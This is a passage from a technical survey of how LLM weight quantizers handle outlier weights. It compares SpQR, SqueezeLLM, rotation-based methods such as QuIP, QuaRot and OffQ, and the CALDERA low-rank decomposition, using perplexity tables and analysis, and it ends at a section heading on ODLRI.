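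Whether SpQR treats a weight as an outlier depends on the quantization grid, so the same threshold can give very different outlier shares at different bit widths. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) reports a reproduction of SpQR on LLaMA-3-8B with groups of 16 and a threshold setting of 0.2. SpQR marked 1.71% of the weights as outliers at 3 bits but only 0.031% at 4 bits, so at least 98% of the 3-bit outliers were not outliers at 4 bits. The extra bit reduces the grid step from 1/7 to 1/15 of the range, which cuts the squared rounding error by a factor of about 4.6 and brings most of these weights below the threshold.

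### What the format costs

Small groups would normally be expensive. A 16-bit step size and a 16-bit zero point for every 16 weights would add 2 bits per weight. SpQR reduces this cost by quantizing the step sizes and zero points too. In the example that Dettmers and colleagues give, the weights, step sizes and zero points all take 3 bits, and each block of 16 groups also needs four 16-bit numbers to decode its step sizes and zero points. The average cost per weight is

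3 + (3 + 3)/16 + 64/(16 × 16) = 3.625 bits.

Each outlier adds a 16-bit value and a 16-bit column index, for a total of between 32.03 and 32.1 bits with the row counts. If 1% of the weights are outliers, they add about 0.32 bits per weight and bring the total to about 3.95. Half of that addition records the outliers' positions. The final version of SpQR stores the distance from the previous outlier in the row instead of the full column index, which reduces the index to 8 or 9 bits and the added storage for 1% outliers to about 0.25 bits per weight.

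### The map of sensitive weights in LLaMA-65B

Dettmers and colleagues mapped the sensitivity of every weight in LLaMA-65B under 3-bit GPTQ with one step size per row. They found several patterns, which differed between types of layer:

| Pattern | Where it appears | Explanation that Dettmers and colleagues offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | All or part of the weights for one output coordinate | Some partial rows match a subset of attention heads |
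| Columns | One input coordinate, across all rows | Related to the outlier features in activations |
| Attention heads | Stripes 128 wide: horizontal in Q and K, vertical in O, absent from V and the MLP | Some heads may have more important functions |
| Rotary embedding | Repeats every 64 units in Q and K | Weights for low frequencies are usually more sensitive |
| Unstructured | Individual weights in every layer, more often in the right-hand columns | The excess on the right is probably an artefact of GPTQ |

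Rotary embeddings encode token positions by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates through angles that grow with position, at a different frequency for each pair. Each LLaMA head has 128 coordinates, and the two halves use the same set of frequencies, which would explain the period of 64. The pattern is absent from layers without rotary embeddings. Dettmers and colleagues suggest that the high-frequency coordinates may mainly encode position and depend less on weights that represent content, but they call this an educated guess.

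They tested their explanation for the right-hand excess by shuffling the order in which GPTQ processes the columns, and the excess disappeared. This matches the two-input example, in which no remaining weight could compensate for the last weight's error. The test shows only that the concentration of unstructured outliers on the right is an artefact, not that all such outliers are.

The sensitivity formula also helps interpret the other patterns. At each step, H is the same for every row, so weights in the same column differ in sensitivity only through their rounding errors. A column that is sensitive throughout therefore mostly reflects the layer's inputs. A sensitive row must come from large rounding errors. Because this map uses one step size per row, a single extreme weight could make the whole row's grid coarser and cause those errors.

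The pattern of sensitive weights depends on the quantization grid. Dettmers and colleagues compared one step size per row with separate step sizes for groups of 128 weights in the query matrix of layer 40. With groups, the highest sensitivity was confined to a band 128 columns wide, which contained one input coordinate of unusually high variance. With one step size per row, errors were high across entire rows.

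The head stripes are less likely to be effects of the grid, because they follow the architecture. Each head uses 128 rows of Q and K and 128 columns of O, which explains the stripes' direction. The bands of large weights that Dewage and colleagues found run in the same directions. But even within a sensitive head, sensitivity varies considerably from weight to weight. A map of sensitivity alone does not show what a head does, or whether the sensitive weights function differently from their neighbours.

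### The stored value is not the original weight

An outlier stays in 16-bit precision, but its value changes. Until GPTQ reaches the outlier's column, it adjusts the outlier to cancel rounding errors from earlier columns in the same row. In the two-input example, if the first weight rounds up by 0.01 and the second is an outlier, SpQR stores the second weight minus 0.009. Dettmers and colleagues also point out that SpQR may select a weight because GPTQ can use it to compensate for errors in many others, even if the selected weight causes little error itself.

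In the first version of the storage format, Dettmers and colleagues keep memory access simple by leaving a low-bit code in the dense matrix at each outlier's position and adjusting the 16-bit value to account for it. The sparse value is then a correction to the code, so deleting S would leave a crudely rounded weight rather than a zero.

The values in S combine original weights with corrections that depend on the calibration text, the column order, the group size and the number of bits, so they are not a sample of what the model learned. To learn what these weights do in the model, a researcher should take only their positions from SpQR and change the values at those positions in the original matrix. The researcher should also check the positions under other settings, because so few of the outliers found in LLaMA-3-8B at 3 bits were still outliers at 4 bits.

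### How much the outliers help

In some cases, Dettmers and colleagues found that 1% of the weights accounted for over 75% of the total quantization error. When they published SpQR in 2023, it was the first method to compress models to this size while keeping perplexity within 1% of the original. Their results for LLaMA-7B on WikiText2, a standard test set of Wikipedia text, include several settings of both SpQR and GPTQ:

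| Method | Bits per weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 5.68 |
| GPTQ | 5.07 | 5.72 |
| SpQR | 4.63 | 5.73 |
| GPTQ | 4.07 | 5.88 |
| GPTQ | 4.00 | 6.13 |
| Rounding to nearest | 4.00 | 6.43 |
| SpQR | 3.94 | 5.87 |
| SpQR | 3.45 | 5.88 |

The most quoted comparison, a perplexity of 5.87 for SpQR against 6.13 for 4-bit GPTQ, overstates SpQR's advantage, because GPTQ reached 5.88 with a setting that used only 0.07 more bits. At about equal perplexity, SpQR still saved a substantial 0.4 to 0.6 bits per weight.

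Much of this saving probably comes from the small groups rather than the outliers. The near-lossless setting that Dettmers and colleagues list for LLaMA-30B uses 4-bit weights in groups of 16, which takes 4.625 bits per weight before counting outliers. If LLaMA-7B used the same groups, at most about 0.03% of its weights could have been stored as outliers within its total of 4.63 bits per weight.

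The LLaMA-65B results allow a more direct check. With groups of 8 and no outliers in the bit count, 3-bit SpQR reached a perplexity of 3.688 at 3.875 bits. The main result, which adds outliers to the same group sizes, was 3.68 at 3.90 bits, so the outliers made almost no difference in that setting.

The outliers made a larger difference with coarser groups. Starting from a 3-bit version of LLaMA-65B with a perplexity of about 3.74, Dettmers and colleagues compared three choices of what to keep at higher precision: individual weights selected by SpQR's test, whole rows with the largest output error, and whole columns selected by an earlier criterion for outlier features. Keeping individual weights lowered perplexity significantly faster than keeping rows or columns, even after counting the memory their indices take. The gain was modest in absolute terms, since the plotted perplexities span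 only about 0.08 for outlier shares up to 4%.

This result is compatible with the map, where many sensitive weights lie in rows and columns. A sensitive row or column can still contain many weights that lie close to a grid point, and storing those at 16 bits would waste memory. The small groups also already adapt the step size to parts of rows. The comparison shows that scattered storage corrects rounding errors efficiently, but not that the important structure in the matrix is itself scattered.

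SpQR has held up less well on a newer model. In the *Beyond Activation Alignment* reproduction, LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity rose from 7.25 uncompressed to 7.44 with SpQR at 4.63 bits per weight. This 2.6% increase exceeded the 1% target. With 3-bit weights, the large share of outliers raised the actual size to 4.12 bits per weight, and perplexity rose to 7.85. SpQR still did much better than plain 4-bit GPTQ, which had a perplexity of 8.35. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 47.7% with SpQR at 4.63 bits and to 42.5% at 4.12 bits.

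### Outlier isolation in current quantizers

Some current quantizers isolate outliers similarly. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) cites SpQR as a forerunner and extracts about 0.3% of the weights, using 32 bits for each. TACQ (2025) uses gradients to identify the 0.35% of weights most critical to one chosen task, and keeps those.

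The main practical drawback is speed, because graphics processors handle scattered entries poorly. With a standard sparse-matrix library, SpQR generated 30 tokens per second on LLaMA-7B, compared with 47 for the uncompressed model. Dettmers and colleagues had to write their own routine to reach 57. *FlashQuant* (2026) continues work on the same problem of combining dense and sparse multiplication.

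Chen and colleagues point out that SpQR chooses a group's outliers and step sizes before GPTQ has finished adjusting the group's weights, so an adjusted weight can end up outside the range of the grid. SpQR then clips it to the nearest end, which can cause a large error. Their replacement, SSQR, runs GPTQ without clipping and stores every weight that overflows the grid as an outlier. It adjusts the step sizes until the outliers make up a chosen share of the weights, which was between 1% and 5% in tests on Qwen3-8B. SSQR's outliers are therefore even more clearly a product of the quantization process than SpQR's. Chen and colleagues got lower perplexity with another of their methods, which has no sparse part and uses shorter codes for common values and longer codes for rare ones.

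Other quantizers try to remove outliers rather than store them. *CodeQuant* (2026) describes this as one of two main approaches, the other being to keep outliers at higher precision. Methods of this kind usually apply transformations, such as rotations, that leave the model's output unchanged. *OSAQ* (2026) instead adds a correction to the weights along directions that barely affect the loss, which shrinks the outliers before quantization. Newer 4-bit number formats such as MXFP4 and NVFP4 use groups of 32 and 16 weights, respectively, and Chen and colleagues note that scaling each group to its largest weight avoids clipping.

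Tsigkounakis, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization of Large Models with Weight Outliers and Sparsity*, split each matrix into a quantized part, a low-rank part and a sparse part. They search for a good split by simulated annealing, a form of randomized trial and error. The sparse part holds outlier rows, which are hard to assign to either S or L with robust PCA.

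## SqueezeLLM: large weights and sensitive weights as two separate groups

SpQR stores a weight exactly either because its rounding error does damage or because its size makes the grid coarser for its neighbours. SqueezeLLM, which Kim and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses a separate rule for each case. One picks the largest weights, and the other picks the weights whose changes affect the model's loss most. Kim and colleagues also tested the two groups separately, which gives some evidence on whether they are the same weights.

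### From the loss to a score for each weight

Let w be the vector of all the weights and d the change that quantization makes to it. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates the effect on the model's loss:

loss(w + d) ≈ loss(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian of the loss. (SpQR's H describes a single layer's output error.) Kim and colleagues assume that training has converged, so that g is about zero and only the last term matters. A full Hessian for 7 billion weights would be far too large to compute, so they make two more approximations. They replace H with the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of gₛgₛᵀ over calibration samples s, where gₛ is the gradient on one sample. They then drop everything off the diagonal. Quantization should now minimize

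Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))²,

where Q(wᵢ) is the rounded weight and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient for weight i.

The score Fᵢ does not depend on the size of the weight. For a single token, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is input j times the gradient of the loss with respect to output i. A weight therefore scores high when it connects a large input to an output that strongly affects the loss. SpQR's score accounts for the inputs but not for how strongly each output affects the loss.

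Critics have challenged both the zero-gradient assumption and the diagonal approximation. The expansion only requires the average gradient to be zero, so it still holds if trained language models produce gradients on individual texts, as *GWQ* (2024) objects. If the gradient were zero on every text, all the Fisher scores would be zero.

The objection to the diagonal approximation is stronger. *GuidedQuant* (2025) calls it "highly inaccurate", citing earlier measurements on small image networks, and *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) reports direct evidence of off-diagonal structure in large language models. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) uses the approximation but says there is no particular reason to expect the off-diagonal terms to be small.

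*Neural Weight Compression for Language Models* (2025) defends a diagonal approximation of the layer-output Hessian by arguing that an outlier feature makes its own diagonal entry dominate. That argument supports the approximation only in the outlier feature's column. If an ordinary input with a mean square of 1 has a correlation of 0.1 with a feature 20 times larger, the off-diagonal entry for the pair is 2, twice the ordinary input's diagonal entry.

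### Placing levels near sensitive weights

SqueezeLLM spaces its quantization levels unevenly. It gives each row of the matrix its own lookup table, which holds eight levels at 3 bits, and stores each weight as an index into that table. It chooses the levels with weighted k-means, which repeatedly assigns every weight to the nearest level and then moves each level to the Fisher-weighted average of the weights assigned to it.

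Suppose nine weights of 0.010 and one of 0.030 share a level. Their plain average is 0.012. If the tenth weight has a Fisher score 81 times as high as each of the others, the weighted average is 0.028. Using the weighted average instead of the plain one makes the errors on the nine smaller weights nine times as large, but reduces the Fisher-weighted squared error about eightfold.

Kim and colleagues compared Fisher weighting with weighting each error by the squared input alone, which approximates the layer's output error. On LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, Fisher weighting lowered perplexity by up to about 0.3 more. Both weightings are diagonal, so the comparison supports using the model's loss but provides little evidence about the missing off-diagonal terms.

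### Two rules for the sparse part

SqueezeLLM splits the matrix as W = D + S, where D is the dense part that it quantizes and S is a sparse part containing two groups of weights. The first group is the large weights, which fall outside lower and upper thresholds set at percentiles of the weight distribution and make up about 0.4% of the matrix. The second is the sensitive weights, the 0.05% with the highest Fisher scores. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 67,000 large weights and 8,400 sensitive ones. As in SpQR, the rest of the matrix does not have to be low-rank.

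Removing the large weights narrows the range that the levels must cover. Removing the sensitive ones protects them from rounding and stops them from pulling levels away from the other weights. S holds original trained values because SqueezeLLM does not adjust weights to compensate for rounding errors elsewhere. This makes S a better starting point than SpQR's sparse part for studying what the weights do.

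The nonzero entries of S are unevenly distributed, with a few rows in the first block of LLaMA-7B holding far more than the others. This fits the bands of large weights that Dewage and colleagues found. With a standard sparse-matrix routine, the imbalance more than doubled the running time, so Kim and colleagues wrote a routine that gives each processor thread the same number of nonzero entries. That cut the added time to 10–20%.

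### What each step adds

For LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, Kim and colleagues' tables list perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, as 7.75 with no sparse part, 7.67 with only the sensitive weights in S, and 7.56 with both groups. The uncompressed model scores 7.08, and uniform rounding scores 28.26. In their introduction, they give the benefit of S as a drop from 7.75 to 7.58, but in their method section they give it as a drop from 7.67 to 7.56, which counts only the gain from adding the large weights.

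| Weights in S | Plain k-means | Fisher-weighted k-means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.08 | 7.75 |
| 0.05% (sensitive) | 8.10 | 7.67 |
| 0.45% (sensitive and large) | 7.61 | 7.56 |

Better levels therefore account for 20.5 of the 20.7 points between uniform rounding and the full method, while isolating weights accounts for only 0.19. Of that 0.19, the sensitive weights contribute 0.08 and the large ones 0.11, although there are eight times as many large ones. Isolation looks more useful relative to the uncompressed model, since it closes more than a quarter of the 0.67-point gap that remains after the levels are improved.

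How much each technique improves perplexity also depends on the order in which they are applied. With plain k-means, moving 0.05% of the weights into S lowers perplexity by almost 10 points. Once S holds 0.45% of the weights, Fisher weighting lowers it by only another 0.05. The two techniques mostly solve the same problem, since a sensitive weight can be protected either by placing a quantization level near it or by moving it into S.

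Extracting more than 0.05% of the weights by sensitivity brought little further gain. Extra bits are also more useful in the dense part than in the sparse part, S. On LLaMA-2-7B, 4-bit weights with no sparse part reached a WikiText2 perplexity of 5.62 at 4.04 bits per weight, while 3-bit weights with 1.5% in S reached 5.81 at 3.98 bits.

Isolating weights matters much more at 2 bits, where each row has only four levels. Moving 0.1% of the weights into S, half of them large and half sensitive, lowered LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity from 41.02 to 8.56, compared with 4.88 uncompressed. Isolation was not enough for a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025) tested with SqueezeLLM at 2.15 bits per weight in *Task-Circuit Quantization*. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 66.5% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Their own method,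 TACQ, reached 49.2% at 2.10 bits. It scores each weight by the product of its magnitude, gradient and rounding error, whereas neither of SqueezeLLM's rules uses the rounding error.

### Do the two groups overlap?

There seems to be no published count of how many LLaMA weights satisfy both of SqueezeLLM's rules, but one ablation shows that the overlap is incomplete. At every size tested, a sparse part with both groups gave lower perplexity than one with only large weights. The second rule would have added nothing if the most sensitive weights had all been among the largest.

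If size and sensitivity were unrelated, about 34 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would count as both large and sensitive. An overlap 100 times larger would still include only 40% of the sensitive weights, so most sensitive weights could be of ordinary size even if size and sensitivity were strongly associated.

The closest available measurement suggests that large weights and sensitive weights are associated. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) compared the largest parameters of several networks with the directions in which the loss curves most. The overlap was small in absolute terms but far above chance, by a factor of more than 1,000 in some cases. These directions come from the full Hessian, while SqueezeLLM uses diagonal Fisher scores, so the figure doesn't transfer directly.

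Landge, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Structure as a Proxy for Saliency*, report a much higher overlap of up to 67%, but between different rules. They compared the largest entries of a rank-8 approximation with weights chosen by a score modelled on SpQR's. Their score uses the squared weight in place of the squared rounding error, so it favours large weights. They tested only DistilBERT, a small older model.

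Little overlap between the two groups would mean that "outlier" covers two kinds of weight that need different experiments. A high Fisher score means that a small change to the weight increases the loss a lot. Deleting a weight changes it by its full size, so the same expansion predicts a loss increase of ½Fᵢwᵢ². Deleting a tiny sensitive weight or a large insensitive one may therefore do little harm. The expansion predicts the most damage from deleting weights that are both large and sensitive, but it may be inaccurate for changes that big.

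### Which rule picks better weights?

Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, compared rules for choosing which weights to keep at high precision. Their method, CherryQ, keeps 1/256 of each matrix at 16 bits and continues training the model while quantizing the rest. On LLaMA-2-7B at 3 bits with groups of 128, WikiText2 perplexity was 6.90 with no weights kept at 16 bits, 6.58 with weights chosen by magnitude, 6.03 by the size of their inputs, and 5.93 by Fisher score.

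Fisher scores clearly beat magnitude here, but input size did almost as well. This may be because CherryQ spares whole columns. Averaging Fisher scores down a column removes most of the differences between outputs, leaving mainly the size of the input. The result is therefore stronger evidence for sparing columns with large inputs than for sparing individually chosen sensitive weights.

Cui and Wang also tested whether the selection depends on the calibration text. Across six models, selections shared 63–90% of their weights when the text samples came from the same dataset, and 60–86% when they came from different datasets. Random selections would share about 0.4%, so the selection depends mostly on the model, although up to 40% of it changes with the text.

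*Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about magnitude. In its ablation for very low bit widths, magnitude was a more reliable criterion than a Hessian score for choosing which weights to protect, and it gave a lower quantization error. The two results may be compatible, because large weights often cause the largest rounding errors, while Fisher scores estimate the effect on the loss.

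### LegoLM: special entries or a range effect?

*LegoLM* (Bingham, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, which seems to show that a few weights are indispensable. When Bingham replaced every weight in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7.2 billion parameters, with the nearest of 128 values shared by the whole model, perplexity rose by 1,134,279%, from 5.01 to about 57,000. When he left unchanged the 1% of weights farthest from their nearest shared value, it rose by only 0.03%. This criterion tends to select large weights, but it is not the same as ranking by magnitude.

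Other results in the same table show that the spared weights don't need high precision. Ordinary 8-bit rounding of every weight raised perplexity by 0.04%. Even 4-bit rounding, with at most 16 levels per row, raised it by only 17.85%. These grids extend to the largest weight in each row, so no weight ends up far from a level. Bingham's 128 values do not extend as far, because he fitted them to a sample of at most 3 million weights, about one in 2,400, which probably missed the most extreme ones. Any weight beyond the outermost value shrinks to that value.

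*ICQuant* (2025) also points to a range effect, since the largest 5% of weights in a row take up about half the range in the models it covers. ICQuant gives these weights their own low-bit levels instead of storing them at 16 bits. In a row of LLaMA-2-7B, two sets of 2-bit levels gave about the same resolution as one set of 3-bit levels. *XFP* (2026) still stores outliers exactly, using 18 bytes for each, which adds 2.9 bits per weight at its default limit of 2% of the weights.

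Storing the largest weights separately can reduce rounding error even when no weight is unusual. In a row of 4,096 Gaussian weights, removing the largest 0.4% by magnitude narrows the range from about 7.3 to 5.8 standard deviations, which cuts the squared error of uniform rounding by more than a third. *TORQUE* (Ben Basat, Mitzenmacher and Vargaftik, 2026) uses the same effect. It applies a random rotation that makes the values approximately Gaussian, then keeps the largest rotated values at high precision so that the rest can have finer levels. Its experiments cover activations and retrieval data, not weights.

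One of Kim and colleagues' ablations is harder to explain by a narrower weight range alone. With uniform 3-bit rounding on LLaMA-2-7B, moving 0.05% of the weights into S lowered WikiText2 perplexity from 542 to 27.4, but moving 4.5% lowered it only to 23.6. At 4 bits, perplexity stayed at about 5.95 as that share rose from 0.05% to 4.5%. If the grid had narrowed as more large weights were removed, perplexity should have kept falling, so the grid probably kept its original range. If so, the drop from 542 to 27.4 came from storing a few sensitive weights exactly.

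The collapse in Bingham's experiment also shows that at least some of Mistral-7B's extreme weights must keep roughly their original size. It does not show how many, and a single weight could be responsible. It also does not show that their positions matter, because he did not apply errors of the same size to randomly chosen ordinary weights. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, with eight shared values, it gives the share of weights beyond the outermost threshold as 12% in one place and 3% in another.

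## Quantizers that rotate outliers away or put them in the low-rank part

SpQR and SqueezeLLM protect the quantization grid by storing a few weights outside it. Two other families of quantizers use no sparse part. One rotates each weight matrix into coordinates where no entry is unusually large. The other adds a low-rank matrix to the quantized one, and a 2025 version uses the low-rank matrix for weights that SpQR would tend to put in the sparse part. If these methods work as well as sparse storage, the sparse part may be a convenient way to store weights rather than a distinct kind of structure in them.

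### What rotation does to a large entry

*QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) replaces W with UWVᵀ before quantizing, where U and V are orthogonal matrices (their transposes are their inverses). The layer then multiplies its input x by V, then by the quantized matrix, then by Uᵀ, which gives Wx apart from rounding error.

Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and right angles. If U and V are orthogonal, replacing a weight matrix W with UWVᵀ turns each term σuvᵀ of its singular value decomposition into σ(Uu)(Vv)ᵀ, so the singular vectors change but the singular values don't. The individual entries of W can change completely.

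Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a single nonzero entry a, and U and V are normalized Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. Multiplying by U spreads the entry down its column as 4,096 entries of size a/64. Multiplying by Vᵀ then spreads each of those along its row, giving 16.8 million entries of size a/4,096. The outlier of 0.2 from the background example shrinks to 0.00005. A Gaussian bulk stays Gaussian when rotated, so the largest weight in that example falls back to about 0.11, and the 4-bit step falls from 0.029 to 0.016. The outlier still contributes exactly as much to the layer's output as before.

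Rotation can also create outliers. The spread spike in the same example has strength 3.84 and shifts every entry by 0.0009. Standard Hadamard matrices have one row and one column that are all positive, so rotating with them without random sign flips gathers the whole spike into one entry of 3.84, or 192 standard deviations. Quantizers avoid this by first flipping the signs of randomly chosen rows and columns. The largest shift from the spike is then typically about 0.014, less than one standard deviation.

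The same calculation exposes a weakness in robust PCA. Rotation doesn't change the nuclear norm, which depends only on singular values, but it does change the sum of absolute values. At the default λ of 1/64, Principal Component Pursuit assigns a lone entry a to S. After the Hadamard rotation, the entry adds a to the objective if placed in L but 64a if placed in S, so the solver assigns it to L, even though the matrix has the same singular values and computes the same function once the rotation is undone.

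### From QuIP to OffQ

Chee and colleagues call a weight matrix incoherent when its largest entry is at most a small multiple μ of the root mean square entry. (The recovery condition in robust PCA concerns singular vectors instead.) They also want the main directions of the layer's inputs spread over many coordinates, and multiplying by V does this too. An outlier input feature is then spread over many coordinates, so it no longer makes any single column of the rotated matrix especially sensitive.

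They prove that their rounding step without rotation is equivalent to GPTQ, which makes for a fairly direct comparison. These are WikiText2 perplexities for OPT-30B, an older open model that scores 9.56 uncompressed:

| Rounding method | Bits | Without rotation | With QuIP's processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest value | 3 | 1,564.9 | 9.89 |
| Nearest value | 2 | 41,547.8 | 12.04 |
| GPTQ | 3 | 10.32 | 9.79 |
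| GPTQ | 2 | 71.70 | 11.48 |

Rotation accounts for only part of QuIP's improvement. QuIP also rescales the columns and sets the grid's range from the root mean square weight instead of the largest one. In a 3-bit ablation on the much smaller OPT-350M, average perplexity was 42.28 with rotation alone, 32.62 with rescaling alone, and 31.32 with both. Changing the range as well lowered it to 26.36.

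*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) switched to Hadamard matrices with random signs, which are faster to multiply by. Its bound on the largest rotated entry is loose. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, there is a 99% probability that no entry exceeds about 45 times the root mean square under this bound, while the largest entry of a Gaussian matrix that size is about 5.5 times. Tseng and colleagues argue that the rotated weights are roughly Gaussian in practice, and they round them eight at a time to a set of points designed for that distribution. At 2 bits and without fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B reached a perplexity of 8.22. Replacing the Hadamard transform with a randomized Fourier transform gave 8.30, so the choice between the two hardly mattered in that test. Tseng and colleagues reject sparse storage because scattered high-precision weights are slow to multiply by.

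Later methods extended rotation to activations. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the hidden state passed between blocks, then quantizes weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits. This raised Llama-2-70B's WikiText2 perplexity by at most 0.47 points. An earlier approach rescaled individual channels, but *DFRot* (2024) points out that this only moves the outliers from the activations into the weights. *SpinQuant* (2024) found that random rotations vary a good deal in quality, so it learns its rotations instead. The learned rotations beat random ones by up to 16.2 points.

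Wang, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *OffQ* that extreme tokens have activation outliers in several channels, but their hidden states all point in nearly the same direction, whatever the token, its position or the layer. OffQ finds this direction from the single most extreme token in each calibration sequence and rotates it into one channel. A second rotation spreads that channel as an equal constant over a group of channels, and the quantizer absorbs the constant into the zero point of its grid.

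With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 6.98 with OffQ, 7.4 with SpinQuant and 7.8 with QuaRot, compared with 6.1 uncompressed. The test slightly favored OffQ, which used a separate grid for every 128 activation channels, while the other methods used one per token. Finding the right direction still matters. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, perplexity rose to 8.27 when they computed the direction from all tokens instead of the most extreme ones.

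Rotation alone can fail outright. QuaRot raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.8 to 4,036, while ResQ, which also rotates but keeps an eighth of the channels at higher precision, raised it only to 8.2. Wang and colleagues trace some of Qwen's outliers to constants that its attention layers add to the keys and values.

The benefit also depends on the number format. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 43 such methods and explains why spreading values helps when a group shares one scale and every value gets the same number of bits. If a coder can give some coordinates more bits, it is better to concentrate the signal in a few of them. Sparse storage, which gives a few weights extra bits, is a crude version of this concentration strategy. Spreading helps less on 4-bit floating-point grids, whose levels are unevenly spaced. On MXFP4, rotating within each block of weights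 helps, but a fixed rotation of the whole vector does serious harm, and Jokar does not explain why.

Jokar finds that the leading mixture-of-experts releases of 2025 and 2026, which route each token through only part of the network, do not rotate their 4-bit weights. Their developers instead use group scales, keep certain sensitive tensors at higher precision and control the weights during training. Other 4-bit releases do use rotated weights.

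### Do outliers depend on the choice of coordinates?

QuaRot rotates the hidden state without changing the model's output before quantization, so two models can compute the same function while only one has outliers. This makes it hard to regard entrywise outliers as intrinsic to the model, since their presence in a matrix depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the matrix's singular values, so any singular spike remains.

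Spikes also depend somewhat on the choice of coordinates. Some of the transforms Jokar surveys stretch or skew the coordinates as well as rotating them. If the neighbouring operation undoes such a transform, the layer's output stays the same, but the singular values of its weight matrix generally change.

One reply is that if a trained matrix has many extreme entries, training has aligned something with the coordinate axes. A randomly rotated matrix would have almost no extreme entries beyond those expected by chance. The alignment therefore needs an explanation, even if the same function could be written without it.

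The elementwise operations inside the network provide a stronger reply. In the MLP of a LLaMA-style model, the gate projection's output goes through a nonlinear function, and the model then multiplies it by the up projection's output, one coordinate at a time. If the two vectors being multiplied are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their elementwise product is (0, 0). Rotating both by the normalized 2 by 2 Hadamard matrix, multiplying them and rotating back gives about (0, 0.71), so the rotation has changed the function. As Wang and colleagues put it, rotation cannot pass through this multiplication, so OffQ rotates the down projection's input only after the multiplication, while the model is running.

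The coordinates of MLP hidden units therefore have a meaning that those of the hidden state lack. The hidden state is easy to rotate once quantizers have moved the normalization step's per-coordinate scales into the next weight matrix, because the remaining step divides by the vector's length, which rotation preserves. Within each attention head, the output projection can cancel a rotation of the values, but queries and keys are harder to rotate because rotary position embeddings tie their coordinates together in pairs.

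| Matrix | Input coordinates (columns) | Output coordinates (rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Q and K | Free to rotate | Free only within each rotary pair |
| V | Free to rotate | Free within each head |
| O | Free within each head | Free to rotate |
| Gate and up | Free to rotate | Fixed |
| Down | Fixed | Free to rotate |

No matrix in the table has both sides fixed. An outlier of size a in the down projection lies in a column that belongs to a definite hidden unit, but its row is an arbitrary coordinate of the hidden state. A Hadamard rotation of the hidden state would turn the outlier into 4,096 entries of size a/64, all in the same column. The meaningful object is therefore the whole column, which is the direction that the hidden unit adds to the hidden state. The row bands that Dewage and colleagues found in Q belong to particular rotary pairs, but a rotation could spread a column band in O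 over the 128 columns of its head.

It is still useful to delete a single weight and see what happens. Deleting the weight in row i and column j removes the effect of input j on output i, and the experiment has the same result in any coordinates. In rotated coordinates, the deletion subtracts a rank-one matrix with 16.8 million small entries. Rotation shows that a quantizer need not store the outlier separately, but it doesn't show whether the model could do without the outlier, because rotation preserves the outlier's effect.

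### CALDERA: a low-rank part that mostly repairs rounding

CALDERA, the method in *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition*, approximates W by Q + L, where Q is quantized to 2 bits and L is a product of two thin matrices. It aims to minimize the squared error in the layer's output on calibration data. Starting with L = 0, it alternates between quantizing W − L to get Q and fitting a new L to W − Q. A randomized Hadamard transform rotates the weights beforehand, so CALDERA combines rotation with a low-rank part.

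The low-rank part helps considerably at 2 bits. The table gives WikiText2 perplexities without fine-tuning, with the factors of L stored at 4 bits.

| Rank of L | Average bits | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No low-rank part (QuIP#) | 2.0 | 8.23 | 13.8 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 7.37 | 10.6 |
| 128 | 2.2 | 6.76 | 9.21 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 6.19 | 8.22 |
| Uncompressed | 16 | 5.12 | 5.54 |

Methods other than adding a low-rank part can recover much of the same loss. Fine-tuning the sign vectors of the Hadamard transform lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 13.8 to 8.44 without a low-rank part, and to 7.34 with a rank-256 part.

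The paper describes L as capturing the largest singular components of W, with Q covering the rest. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assigning Distinct Roles to Quantized and Low-Rank Matrices Toward Optimal Weight Decomposition*, checked how much each part contributes to the layer's output. They ran CALDERA from two starting points, L = 0 and L equal to a low-rank approximation of W. After 15 rounds on matrices from layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, the size of each part's output relative to that of the original layer was:

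| Matrix | Starting point for L | Output of Q | Output of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Zero | 0.961 | 0.073 |
| Key | Approximation of W | 0.401 | 0.664 |
| Down | Zero | 0.996 | 0.049 |
| Down | Approximation of W | 0.181 | 0.869 |

From CALDERA's usual starting point, L mostly corrects rounding errors and contributes little to the output, far less than it would if it held the dominant components of W. From the other starting point, L carries most of the matrix and Q fills in the remainder. The objective allows both splits of the same weights because Q can represent low-rank structure as easily as any other kind. Since L depends on where the algorithm starts, it can't be treated as a component that already existed in the weights.

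SLiM, a method in Mozaffari's thesis, prunes and quantizes a model, then computes low-rank matrices to recover what both steps lost.

### ODLRI: sensitive columns in the low-rank part

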